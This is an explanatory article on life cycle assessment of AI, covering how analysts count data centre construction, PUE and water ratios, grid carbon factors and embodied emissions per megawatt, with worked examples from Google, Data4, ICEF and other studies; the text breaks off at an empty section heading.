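# How life cycle assessments of AI account for data centre construction and infrastructure

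## What does a life cycle assessment of AI count, and where does the data centre come in?

A life cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental burdens of a product or service from raw materials to disposal. For an AI system, these burdens come from the chips and servers, the electricity used to train and run the model, and the data centre, which houses, powers and cools the servers. Greenhouse gases get most of the attention, but an LCA can also cover water, minerals and toxic releases.

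Most assessments of AI estimate the data centre's emissions by multiplying the electricity the servers use by a ratio that allows for cooling and power losses, and then by the carbon intensity of the grid. This method is simple and sometimes good enough, but it covers only the running of the data centre. It leaves out the emissions from building it, re-equipping it and eventually demolishing it.

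### Four steps, with one query as the example

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method for life cycle assessment in *Environmental management* (2006), better known as ISO 14040, and confirmed it as current in 2022. A companion standard, ISO 14044, gives the detailed requirements. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality (BBSQ) uses the same text as ISO 14040 in its draft national standard, *Environmental management* (2023). An assessment has four phases: goal and scope, inventory, impact assessment and interpretation. For AI, the goal might be to find the carbon footprint of one chatbot query.

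In the goal and scope phase, the analyst picks a functional unit, which is the amount of service to which all environmental burdens relate. BBSQ's text gives the example of comparing paper towels with an air dryer on the basis of the same number of pairs of hands dried. "One query" is a poor unit unless the analyst also specifies the model and the length of the answer, since one user may want a single word and another an hour of programming. The analyst then draws the system boundary, which sets which processes count. This determines whether a query includes a share of the burdens from the training run and the data centre building.

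The inventory lists physical flows, such as electricity. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives power measurements for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. A machine with eight TPU v5e chips draws 1,171 watts on average, or about 146 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the host computer's power. A hypothetical query that occupies one chip for ten seconds therefore uses 0.41 watt-hours. Adding Google's average overhead of 10% for cooling and power losses brings that to 0.45 watt-hours. A full inventory would also list the query's tiny share of the silicon, steel, copper and concrete, and of any refrigerant that leaks from the cooling plant.

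Impact assessment converts those flows into a common unit. For climate, this is usually CO2-equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect over a hundred years. The query's electricity produces about 0.16 grams of CO2-equivalent at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids Google used in 2023. Making and shipping the hardware and building the data centre add roughly 0.02 grams, of which construction accounts for 0.003. These figures assume that the chips serve queries every second of a six-year life, so idle time would increase the hardware and construction emissions assigned to each query. Water and toxicity need their own conversion factors. ISO sees no scientific basis for merging all the results into one score, because weighing carbon against water is a value judgement.

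In the interpretation phase, the analyst tests whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions, such as a dirtier grid or a chip that sits idle half the day. The analyst often then goes back and revises the scope.

BBSQ's boundary rules list the manufacture, maintenance and decommissioning of capital equipment among the things to consider, and a data centre is capital equipment. But the same rules do not require analysts to quantify flows that would not significantly change the conclusions. Analysts need at least a rough estimate for the building to know that they can safely ignore it. Schneider and colleagues estimated that construction made up less than 5% of lifetime emissions, and gave this small share as their reason for using a simple method. The figure may well be right for Google, but it also depends on that simple method.

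### Words for dividing things up

Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases from making, transporting, installing, replacing and disposing of physical things. Operational emissions come from the energy that runs the facility. Assigning a share of a building's embodied emissions to a ten-second query takes two more steps, amortisation and allocation. Amortisation spreads one-off emissions over the years of use. Schneider and colleagues spread a machine's emissions over six years and those from data centre construction over 20. Allocation divides shared emissions among users by a rule such as energy use, reserved power or floor area. Google allocates by energy use, and other rules can give quite different results.

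Assessments can also be either attributional or consequential. An attributional assessment assigns each query a share of existing environmental burdens, including those of a data centre that has already been built. A consequential assessment estimates what changes because of a decision. One extra query does not lead anyone to build a data centre, so its consequential share of the building is close to zero. A plan to serve a billion more queries a day might require a new site and perhaps a new power station, and the assessment would then count both in full. ISO 14040 describes the two approaches in an annex without using either name.

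### Scopes, and two carbon figures for the same electricity

Companies mostly report emissions under a different scheme, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which covers one company for one year instead of one product for its whole life. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* divides the emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 is emissions from sources that the company owns or controls. In a data centre these are mainly diesel burned in backup generators and leaking refrigerant.
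- Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else in the value chain, in 15 categories. New buildings and servers fall under "capital goods". Another category takes in the extraction and transport of power-station fuel, along with losses on the grid.

The electricity shortcut covers scope 2 and very little else.

Under these rules, a company reports all the emissions from building a new data centre in the year it acquires it, so its reported emissions spike during a building boom. An LCA spreads the same emissions over decades. Schneider and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier work on corporate reports found construction and manufacturing so prominent when their own assessment did not. A company that rents its data centre may not report the construction at all, because the GHG Protocol requires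 it to report emissions from operating leased assets but makes reporting those from construction optional. Scopes also can't be added up across companies without double counting, because a power station's scope 1 emissions are also part of its customers' scope 2 emissions.

Companies with power contracts have to report their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates, while the market-based method uses the electricity the company has contracted for. Google's location-based figure for 2023 was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its purchases of carbon-free power reduced this by 231 grams, to a market-based figure of 135.

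Data centre construction makes up a larger share of a chip's emissions under market-based accounting than under location-based accounting. Over six years, a TPU v5e chip accounts for 3,104 kilograms of operational emissions by the location-based method and 1,154 by the market-based method. Its share of data centre construction is 59 kilograms under both, which is 1.7% of the chip's lifetime total under the first and 3.8% under the second. Any claim that construction is negligible should therefore state the accounting method.

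The market-based rules may change. A company can now match its consumption with clean power over a whole year and across a very wide area; the United States and Canada count as a single market. The GHG Protocol proposed requiring large organisations to match their use hour by hour, with power that the grid could plausibly deliver to them. The proposal received nearly 1,100 responses, with little support for either requirement. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several alternative market-based approaches. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported plans for a second consultation later that year and a finished standard in 2027.

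### The parts of a data centre, from the grid connection to the roof

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage. Transformers, starting at a substation at the grid connection, step it down in stages, and switchgear (banks of heavy-duty breakers) routes it and cuts it off when something fails. Batteries in uninterruptible power supplies then carry the load for the short time diesel generators take to start. The generators hardly run in a normal year, so they barely affect any energy ratio, but they are heavy. One Click LCA, which supplies software and data for building assessments, lists a 500-kilovolt-ampere generator set at 8.5 tonnes. Some sites have a complete second set of power supplies in reserve, and the company advises users to double the quantities in that case.

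The power then reaches the racks, the steel frames that hold the servers, which weigh about 90 kilograms each when empty. Equipment like this can be left out of every assessment. The Google assessment stops at the server tray and excludes racks, shelves and network gear, while a building assessor might reasonably regard racks as the tenant's responsibility. EUDCA's *Whole Life Carbon Assessments for Data Centres* (2023), a white paper from the European Data Centre Association, lists racks among the items that set data centres apart from other buildings and can add noticeably to their emissions. It also reports that the industry has not agreed on what an assessment should include.

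Almost all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. Air or liquid absorbs the heat at the chips, and coolant loops of pumps, pipes and heat exchangers carry it out of the hall. Heat rejection equipment then releases it outdoors. Some sites use chillers, which are large refrigeration machines (a 700-kilowatt model weighs about 6.5 tonnes). For much of the year, others can use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, or cooling towers, which evaporate water. The building that houses the data centre needs a frame that can bear far heavier floor loads than an office frame.

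These parts wear out at very different rates. AI servers last about six years on Google's assumption. For the rest, engineers' rules of thumb are roughly as follows, and actual lives vary a lot with use and maintenance:

| Part | Rough service life |
|---|---|
| Grid connection and large transformers | 30 to 40 years |
| Switchgear and generators | 20 to 30 years |
| Batteries | about 5 years for lead-acid, 10 to 15 for lithium-ion |
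| Racks | 10 to 20 years, or several generations of server |
| Coolant loops and heat rejection | 15 to 25 years |
| Building frame | 50 years or more |

Schneider and colleagues use a single lifetime of 20 years for the building and its power and cooling equipment instead of this range, which is too short for concrete and too long for batteries. The two errors have opposite effects on the result, and nobody can calculate the net effect without a list of the parts.

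### Which stages of a building's life can an electricity ratio represent?

Building assessors have their own standard, EN 15978, which divides a building's life into lettered stages. CEN's *Sustainability of construction works* (2026) replaced the 2011 edition. The stages below follow the older edition, which EUDCA applied to data centres.

| Stage | What it covers in a data centre | Can a ratio on electricity represent it? |
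|---|---|---|
| A1–A3 Product | Raw materials, and the manufacture of structure and plant | No |
| A4–A5 Construction | Transport to site, excavation, installation | No |
| B1 Use | Refrigerant leaks | No |
| B2–B5 Upkeep | Maintenance, repair, replacement, refurbishment | No |
| B6 Operational energy | Electricity for servers, cooling and power losses; gas burned on site | Yes for electricity; fuel needs its own emission factor |
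| B7 Operational water | Cooling water, taps and toilets | Only with a separate water ratio |
| C1–C4 End of life | Demolition, transport, waste processing, disposal | No |
| D Beyond the boundary | Credits for reuse, recycling and exported energy | No |

British surveyors now use a slightly longer list of stages, which adds an optional stage A0 and splits stage D in two, according to One Click LCA's *UK guidance for a refurbishment/retrofit submission in accordance with RICS 2nd edition*.

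Power usage effectiveness (total facility energy divided by the energy delivered to IT equipment) describes only one stage, B6. This omission matters when an operator improves B6 at the expense of other stages. For example, if an operator scraps working chillers ten years early and installs more efficient ones, the ratio falls, but it excludes the emissions from making the new chillers, which are counted in the replacement stage. A focus group of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warned more generally in *Assessing Environmentally Efficient Data Centre and Cloud Computing* (2021) that attention to energy efficiency alone may simply shift burdens to other parts of the life cycle.

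An analyst can still add construction to the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, provided someone has assessed the building first. Google's figures work out at about 7 grams per kilowatt-hour for all five chips in its study, because the study allocates construction emissions by energy use. That adds 2% on a grid at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour and would add nearly a quarter on a very clean grid at 30 grams.

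## How do facility ratios turn server electricity into carbon and water?

Written out, the electricity shortcut for carbon is:

Carbon = IT energy × PUE × grid carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) scales the servers' electricity up to that of the whole facility, and grid carbon intensity turns the result into emissions. Water needs two terms, because some of it evaporates at the data centre and some at the power stations:

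Water = IT energy × (on-site WUE + PUE × off-site water per kWh)

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. On-site water use is therefore IT energy multiplied by WUE, without PUE, because WUE already divides all the site's water by IT energy alone. The calculation for off-site water does include PUE, because power stations must also generate the electricity that goes to cooling and power losses.

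If servers use 1,000 kWh in a hypothetical facility with a PUE of 1.2, the facility buys 1,200 kWh. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, that electricity causes 480 kg of emissions. Cooling uses 1 litre of water on site per kWh of server energy, or 1,000 litres. Power stations use 2 litres per kWh purchased, or 2,400 litres, which brings the total to 3,400 litres. Applying PUE to the on-site water as well would overstate the total as 3,600 litres.

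When an analyst knows only a site's total load, the model in *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) divides that load by PUE to get the IT load, then multiplies the IT load by WUE to estimate water use.

### Where the IT energy comes from

The ratios are easy to look up, but IT energy is much harder to find. Errors in the IT energy figure are often far larger than any error in the PUE.

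In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the electricity used by the Google machines that served text prompts to the Gemini assistant in May 2025. They counted the AI chips, the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and the facility overhead given by PUE. They left out training, data storage, users' devices and the external network, and treated networking inside the data centre as negligible.

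The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

| Component | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power losses and other overhead | 0.02 |

A narrower count of only the chips at Google's most efficient sites gave 0.10 watt-hours. PUE accounts for very little of the difference. Google calculated the "median" by ranking its models by average energy per prompt and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so a few very heavy prompts barely affect the result.

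Outsiders have to infer how much energy a model uses. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) did this for 30 language models. They multiplied each model's response time, taken from public performance data, by an assumed share of a server's power and then by PUE. They estimated that a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 100 tokens (word fragments) in and 300 out, used 0.42 watt-hours.

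That figure assumes that a server handles eight requests at once. In the study's sensitivity test, increasing the number from four to eight cut the energy per prompt by about 45%, and increasing it from eight to sixteen cut it by another 43%. The same short query could therefore use roughly 0.24 to 0.76 watt-hours. The study's PUE for Microsoft's data centres, 1.12, adds only 12% to the servers' energy use.

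*The carbon impact of AI video generation* (Carbon Trust, 2026) ranks four ways to determine a video's electricity use, from most to least preferred: direct measurement, a prediction model, metered totals divided among the videos, and published proxies. The analyst then multiplies the result by PUE and the grid's emission factor. For an eight-second clip at 720p, the Carbon Trust started from a predicted 381 watt-hours for the graphics chips and raised this to 494 to cover other IT equipment and a PUE of 1.1. The prediction is based on a study of a single text-to-video model, so it may not apply to others.

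A reading of server electricity depends on where the meters sit. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, measured Kuma, a computing cluster at the Swiss university EPFL, while it ran a standard benchmark. Meters in the racks showed an average of 274 kilowatts at full chip power. In later measurements, meters on the supply rails above the racks showed 292 kilowatts, partly because the rails also fed cooling fans and the network of an extension to the cluster. If a site's PUE already counts such fans as overhead, multiplying the higher reading by PUE counts them twice.

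### Which carbon factor?

Google's prompt produced 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, based on Google's 2024 market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The other 0.010 grams comes mostly from making the hardware. Using the location-based factor for the same year, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, would raise the total to about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure.

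Emissions also depend on which year's grid factor is used. For the Kuma cluster, Richart and colleagues used a PUE of 1.3 and Swiss average emission factors of 90 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024 and 57 for 2025. At its most energy-efficient setting the cluster draws about 207 kilowatts, so an hour of the benchmark causes 24.3 kg of emissions with the 2024 factor and 15.4 kg with the 2025 factor, even though the cluster and its cooling are the same.

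Location can matter more than either. The Carbon Trust's factors are 410 grams for the United States, 222 for the United Kingdom and 64 for France, so the electricity for one clip emits more than six times as much carbon in the United States as in France.

Jegham and colleagues assigned a full set of ratios to each provider. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas to those ratios, per kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

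| Provider's models | PUE | On-site WUE (L/kWh) | Off-site water (L/kWh) | Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Carbon (g) | Water (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Microsoft Azure | 1.12 | 0.30 | 3.142 | 353 | 395 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic and Meta, on Amazon Web Services | 1.14 | 0.18 | 3.142 | 385 | 439 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.27 | 1.20 | 6.016 | 600 | 762 | 8.8 |

DeepSeek's row consists entirely of Chinese national averages, while the PUE and on-site water figures for the American hosts come from the companies themselves. DeepSeek looks about twice as bad as the others, and Jegham and colleagues suggest that its high results probably reflect inefficient data centres. They can't show this with their method, because none of the figures in the row describe DeepSeek's own facilities.

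### Two water figures that look far apart

Google reported 0.26 millilitres of water for its median prompt. The ratios used by Jegham and colleagues give about 1.4 millilitres for a short GPT-4o query, more than five times as much.

Most of this gap comes from whether off-site water is counted. Google counted only on-site water, multiplying the prompt's IT energy by a WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. In the GPT-4o figure, about 92% of the water is off-site. Adding off-site water at the same American average of 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour would bring Google's figure to about 1.0 millilitre per prompt. This comparison is rough because Google's grids may differ from that average.

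Google's water metric excludes the water used to generate electricity. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), the metrics that operators report typically do the same, although this water can exceed the water used for cooling.

### Server fans count as computing

The electricity used by fans inside an air-cooled server counts as IT energy. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), for example, counts IT energy at the output of the backup power supply and includes the server fans. Liquid cooling removes most of those fans, which reduces IT energy, the denominator of PUE.

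Suppose a data centre uses 900 kWh in its chips and other electronics, 100 kWh in server fans, and 200 kWh in cooling and power losses outside the servers. Its PUE is 1,200 ÷ 1,000, or 1.20. If liquid cooling then cuts fan energy by 80 kWh and nothing else changes, total electricity use falls by 7% to 1,120 kWh, but the PUE worsens to 1,120 ÷ 920, or 1.22.

Real cases have shown part of this effect. *Quantifying data center PUE when introducing liquid cooling*, from the cooling supplier Vertiv, compared four stages of a switch from air to liquid cooling. Fan power fell by 80% between the first stage and the last, which cut IT power by 7%. Vertiv has an interest in selling liquid cooling, but the problem follows from the definition of PUE.

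Two other ratios account for overhead inside the servers. Mission Critical's *Beyond PUE* traces them to Michael Patterson of Intel and a working group on efficient supercomputing. IT power usage effectiveness (ITUE) divides the energy supplied to the IT equipment by the energy that reaches its electronic components, so server fans and power supplies count as overhead. Total power usage effectiveness (TUE) divides the whole facility's energy by that same component energy, so it equals PUE × ITUE. In the example above, TUE improves from 1.33 to 1.24.

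Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* describes a step in which the share of liquid cooling rose from 61.4% to 68.6%. PUE stayed the same, while TUE improved.

Coolant temperature distorts PUE in a similar way. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) draws on measurements of a server running an AI training job with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C. Server power rose by about 0.28% per degree. At that rate, raising the coolant from 20 to 40 °C adds about 5.6% to IT energy. Warmer coolant can save cooling electricity, but the extra server power also lowers PUE because it increases IT energy, the ratio's denominator.

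The carbon formula still works when both inputs come from the same site, because IT energy × PUE then equals the facility's total energy, whether the fans are counted as IT load or overhead. Errors arise when an analyst measures an air-cooled server in a laboratory and multiplies its energy use by the PUE of a liquid-cooled data centre, or ranks two sites by PUE alone. PUE also counts only electricity, so an operator can improve it by evaporating more water, as *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) points out. Nor does it account for reused heat, such as the heat from Kuma that goes into EPFL's central heating in winter.

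### Averages over a year and a fleet

Google's average PUE is 1.09. Facilities around the world mostly run at about 1.5 to 1.6, according to *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025). If an analyst doesn't know where a model runs, the choice between these figures can change its estimated emissions by around 40%.

Averages within one company also hide differences between sites. Google's WUE of 1.15 is a mean over the data centres that support its language models. The company plans to use air cooling in normal operation at all new sites in areas with high water stress, and expects WUE there to approach zero. A prompt served from one of these sites would use almost no cooling water, while one served from a site with cooling towers could use well over the average, so the published figure of 0.26 millilitres would not be accurate for either. No version of WUE weights water use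 by local scarcity.

Climate and season also change PUE. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* cites a simulation of one cooling system in 37 cities, which put annual PUE below 1.40 in most places except hot, humid ones. An annual figure averages the summer peak with the winter low. Electricity also has daily and seasonal swings, and Richart and colleagues note that a yearly national factor smooths them out. An average factor also doesn't show which power stations would respond to extra demand.

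PUE also tends to rise when servers do less work, because some overhead, such as lighting and part of the power losses, continues regardless. For example, a data hall might use 1,000 kWh for IT and 200 kWh for overhead, with half of the overhead fixed. If IT energy halves, overhead falls only to 150 kWh, and PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.30. A new AI data centre that is still filling up may therefore have a PUE well above its design figure.

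Outsiders usually cannot detect such differences. Discussing a possible carbon ranking of supercomputers, Richart and colleagues warn that a site's PUE is only a declared value that nobody can check. Their own PUE figure of 1.3 is an estimate.

### Water taken and water lost

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part that is not returned, mainly because it evaporates. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) confirms that WUE can use either, so two sites with identical cooling can report different WUE values.

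Google calculates its water usage effectiveness (WUE) from the water it consumes, which is 80% of the water it withdraws. If it used withdrawals instead, its WUE would be about 1.44 litres per kilowatt-hour rather than 1.15, and the figure for its median prompt would be about 0.32 millilitres.

Figures labelled water "consumption" don't always count the same water. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* gives WUE in terms of consumption but includes blowdown, the water that operators drain from cooling towers to stop minerals building up. Google subtracts returned water, so its figure would exclude blowdown that went back to a treatment works. The choice between consumption and withdrawal can matter far more for off-site water, because power stations with once-through cooling take in huge volumes from a river or the sea and return most of them. For a grid with such stations,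 the withdrawal factor can be many times the consumption factor. Adding on-site consumption to off-site withdrawal gives a total with no clear meaning.

### What happens before the electricity reaches the site

PUE covers electricity use only from the facility's meter onward. A typical carbon factor covers the fuel burned at the power station. Fuel extraction and power line losses belong to Scope 3, so a study that counts only Scope 2, like that of Jegham and colleagues, leaves them out.

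Tailpipe, a company that estimates cloud customers' emissions, treats line losses as a separate multiplier in *Calculating the Carbon Emissions of LLM Usage*. If the lines in the first example lost 5% of the electricity, power stations would need to generate 1,263 kWh to deliver 1,200 kWh, and emissions would rise from 480 to 505 kg. Fuel extraction would add more, especially where gas leaks from wells and pipelines. Some published factors already include line losses, fuel extraction or both, so an analyst needs to check before adding them.

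### Why analysts keep using the ratios

The main reason is that the inputs are published. Large cloud companies publish a PUE, and several organisations publish emission factors by country. Almost nothing comparable exists for the steel, concrete and cooling plant behind a particular AI service. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of video models for data or methods and received no substantive reply. It also knew of no published proxies for the embodied emissions of a generated video.

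Operational emissions also usually dominate. The Carbon Trust compared a year's share of the building and its power and cooling plant with a year's emissions from running the IT equipment, per square metre of floor:

| Case | Power density and utilisation | IT operation (kg per m² per year) | Building as a share of IT operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 kW/m², 50% | 1,518 | 8% |
| Virginia | 12 kW/m², 65% | 22,944 | 0.51% |
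| Global average grid | 22 kW/m², 80% | 86,070 | 0.14% |

The building's share was 117 kg per square metre per year in all three cases. This is probably too low for the denser halls, since a floor with more than four times the power load needs more transformers and cooling plant. The grid, density and utilisation also all differ between the cases, so the 8% for France isn't due to clean electricity alone. Still, the building's figure would have to be several times higher than assumed to matter much in Virginia.

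The Carbon Trust concluded that analysts should normally include the building, but may leave it out if they show that it is immaterial. The three existing methods it reviewed, from the French standards body AFNOR, the Green Software Foundation and the GHG Protocol's guidance for the technology sector, all count the electricity for cooling but make the embodied emissions of the building structure optional. Richart and colleagues left out the building and cooling plant, which they considered a minor contribution.

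Jegham and colleagues went further and excluded all embodied emissions, including those of the servers. They acknowledge that embodied emissions are typically the largest part of data centre infrastructure's life cycle footprint, but argue that the data vary too much between suppliers and that assigning the full amount to current queries would inflate the results. The data problem is real, but the results would be inflated only if the analyst did not amortise the emissions over the equipment's lifetime.

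### Everything scales with energy

Better measurements would fix many of these faults, but every term in the equations would still be a multiple of IT energy. The equations therefore give a finished hall waiting for its servers no carbon or water footprint. They also give two data centres with the same PUE and the same grid the same carbon per kilowatt-hour, even if one has a complete second set of generators. *Estimating data center water use* notes that WUE likewise excludes the water that first fills the cooling loops.

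To count such things, an analyst has to add a term that depends on something other than energy, such as time. Richart and colleagues estimated 387 tonnes of embodied emissions for Kuma's hardware and spread them over six years of continuous use, which comes to 2.1 grams per second, or about 7.6 kg an hour. That is half the emissions from Kuma's electricity at the 2025 Swiss emission factor.

Richart and colleagues limited each graphics chip to between 200 and 700 watts and found that counting the hardware's embodied emissions raised the best power limit. Computing per unit of energy peaked at 450 watts, where the cluster ran 11% slower than at full power but used 20% less energy. Computing per gram of carbon peaked at 500 watts, because a faster job occupies the hardware for less time and so carries less of its embodied emissions. With electricity at 400 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour,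 hourly emissions from power rise to about 108 kg, and the best limit moves much closer to 450 watts. Adding fixed hourly emissions for the building would also favour faster running.

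## How much carbon goes into building a data centre?

An analyst needs a figure for construction emissions to add the building to an energy-based estimate. Published figures run from about 200 to 1,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per megawatt of capacity. Most of this spread comes from what analysts count. The lowest figures cover only the building, and the highest also include its power and cooling equipment. Differences in the data explain the rest, and one set of figures seems to contain a mistake.

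### Quantity times emission factor

A bottom-up estimate starts with a list of what goes into the building. As EUDCA describes it, the calculation mostly consists of multiplying volumes of materials by emission factors. Equipment, transport and site work come on top:

Construction emissions = sum of (quantity of each material × its emission factor) + equipment + transport + site work

Emission factors for concrete and steel come from databases or from environmental product declarations, in which a manufacturer publishes LCA results for one product. A chiller contains too many materials to list, so analysts usually use a declaration for the whole machine or for a similar model. Transport emissions depend on weight and distance. Emissions from site work come mainly from the diesel and electricity used by construction machinery.

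The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), an annual climate conference in Tokyo, published a worked example in its October 2025 roadmap. The data centre in the example has a capacity of 200 megawatts and a floor area of 93,000 square metres.

- Concrete: 300,000 cubic metres at 410 kilograms of CO2-equivalent each gives 123,000 tonnes.
- Steel: 50 to 75 million kilograms gives 95,000 to 140,000 tonnes, which implies a factor of about 1.9 kilograms per kilogram.

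The total is 218,000 to 263,000 tonnes, or about 1,100 to 1,300 tonnes per megawatt.

These quantities look high. That much concrete would cover the entire floor area to a depth of 3.2 metres. The two materials account for 2,300 to 2,800 kilograms of emissions per square metre, whereas *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing in the ATLAS experiment* (2025) gives 200 to 800 kilograms as typical for reinforced concrete buildings. Data centres need stronger floors than offices, but that is unlikely to explain emissions about three times the top of this range. The floor area might leave out upper storeys or outdoor equipment yards, which would explain the high emissions per square metre but not the amount of material per megawatt.

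### Checking the quantities against a real building

*Data centers Mesurer l'impact pour mieux agir* (2026) is the European operator Data4's assessment of its own data centre at Marcoussis, near Paris, which opened in 2023. The site can supply 5 megawatts to IT equipment and has 4,278 square metres of floor space. Its builders used nearly 5,200 cubic metres of concrete, 500 tonnes of steel and 30 kilometres of cable. Data4 published these quantities but did not put the study through the critical review that ISO standards recommend for public results.

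*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives a third set of quantities, for a generic 10-megawatt site. Here are all three per megawatt:

| | ICEF reference | Data4 | Texas assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (m³) | 1,500 | 1,040 | 500–1,000 |
| Steel (t) | 250–375 | 100 | 50–100 |
| Emissions per m³ of concrete (kg) | 410 | about 260 | 200 |
| Concrete and steel together (t CO2e) | 1,100–1,300 | about 460 | 195–390 |

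The Marcoussis figure of 460 tonnes covers the foundations and load-bearing frame. The figure of 260 kilograms per cubic metre is an inference that assumes the steel has the same factor as in the other two estimates.

With ICEF's emission factors, the Marcoussis quantities would produce about 620 tonnes per megawatt. At least three quarters of the gap between the two sites therefore comes from differences in material quantities, mainly steel, rather than in emission factors. ICEF assumes two and a half to nearly four times as much steel per megawatt as Marcoussis. A larger site would normally need less material per megawatt, so ICEF's reference facility is probably a poor guide to a typical building.

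The highest and lowest emission factors for concrete also look somewhat doubtful. The Texas assessment puts cement's emissions at 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. If cement caused all of concrete's emissions, a factor of 410 kilograms of CO2 per cubic metre would imply about 455 kilograms of cement in each cubic metre, and a factor of 200 kilograms would imply about 220. Ordinary structural concrete contains roughly 300 to 400 kilograms. The first amount is high even for high-strength concrete, and the second is rather low for a frame that supports heavy equipment, unless another binder replaces part of the cement.

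### The estimates on one scale

Bux and colleagues (2025) estimated emissions of 439 kilograms per square metre for the core and shell, meaning the structure and outer envelope. Converting this to a figure per megawatt requires an assumption about how much floor area each megawatt takes up. The result is about 200 tonnes per megawatt using ICEF's floor area, and about 380 tonnes using that of Marcoussis, where each megawatt takes up nearly twice the space.

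*Quantifying Data Center Scope 3 GHG Emissions to Prioritize Reduction Efforts*, by Lin, Bunger and Avelar, gives the most detailed count of equipment. All three work for Schneider Electric, which makes much of that equipment. They modelled a hypothetical 1-megawatt site with 1,198 square metres of floor, two separate power paths and spare cooling units. Their total for all facility infrastructure is 1,829 tonnes.

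| Estimate | What it counts | Tonnes of CO2e per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Texas assessment | Concrete and steel | 195–390 |
| Bux and colleagues, at ICEF's floor area | Core and shell | about 200 |
| Lin and colleagues, building only | Core and shell | 275 |
| Data4, building only | Building materials | about 500 |
| ICEF, table | Concrete and steel | about 550 |
| ICEF, reference facility | Concrete and steel | 1,100–1,300 |
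| Data4, everything up to opening | Building, plant, transport, site work | about 1,320 |
| Lin and colleagues, all infrastructure | Building, plant, racks, cabling | 1,829 |

None of these totals includes servers, or the replacement of plant that wears out later.

The two rows for Lin and colleagues describe the same site and differ only in their boundary. Including the plant raises the site's emissions nearly sevenfold. The "building only" rows differ mainly because they use different emissions figures per square metre. Lin and colleagues assume 230 kilograms, Bux and colleagues assume 439, and Data4's inventory works out at 587. Differences in floor area per megawatt have the opposite effect, since the hypothetical site has the most.

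ICEF's total for its reference facility is almost the same as Data4's full total for Marcoussis, but that is a coincidence. ICEF's total counts only two materials, while Data4's also covers chillers, generators, cables, lorries and site diesel.

Other figures support a total above 1,000 tonnes per megawatt, including plant. Data4's *The key to a sustainable digital economy is data center operators* gives a general range for the company's sites of 6,600 to 10,400 tonnes per megawatt over 20 years. Construction accounts for 20% of that, or roughly 1,300 to 2,100 tonnes. Google's construction figure of 7 grams per kilowatt-hour works out to about 1,200 tonnes per megawatt of average load over 20 years. Its figure per megawatt of capacity would be lower, because a megawatt of average load requires more than a megawatt of capacity.

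### A number that seems to have changed its meaning

The ICEF chapter puts concrete and steel at 1,100 to 1,300 tonnes for the reference facility but at about 550 tonnes in a table. The table lists 275 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per megawatt for structural steel, which is exactly what Lin and colleagues calculated for the whole building. In their breakdown, concrete accounts for 233 of those tonnes and metal for no more than 6. The table therefore appears to count one building twice, and the corrected figure would be about 275 tonnes.

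The chapter also appears to make an error when it scales up to the whole sector, treating 275 tonnes of CO2-equivalent as 275 tonnes of steel and multiplying by an emission factor of 2.4. That would turn 275 tonnes of emissions into 660. If this reading is right, this step alone makes ICEF's sector total too high by 385,000 tonnes for every gigawatt built. It would be safer to recalculate any sector estimate from the original figures.

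The original figure of 275 tonnes isn't very reliable either. Lin and colleagues multiplied the building's floor area by 0.23 tonnes per square metre, a factor from the data centre operator Serverfarm, rather than counting the building's materials. Their 6 tonnes of emissions for metal would cover the production of only about 3 tonnes of steel, compared with 100 tonnes of steel per megawatt at Marcoussis. The concrete figure may include the reinforcing bars, but the estimate for the whole building still seems low.

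Other researchers reuse the model. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede, 2025) divides the 1,829 tonnes among servers according to their power use, for computing centres in Taiwan, the United States, Sweden and Slovenia. This was reasonable when so few alternatives existed, but it means the paper's infrastructure figures are not independent evidence for the 1,829 tonnes. Several papers with similar results may all depend on the same hypothetical building.

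### What "concrete and steel" leaves out

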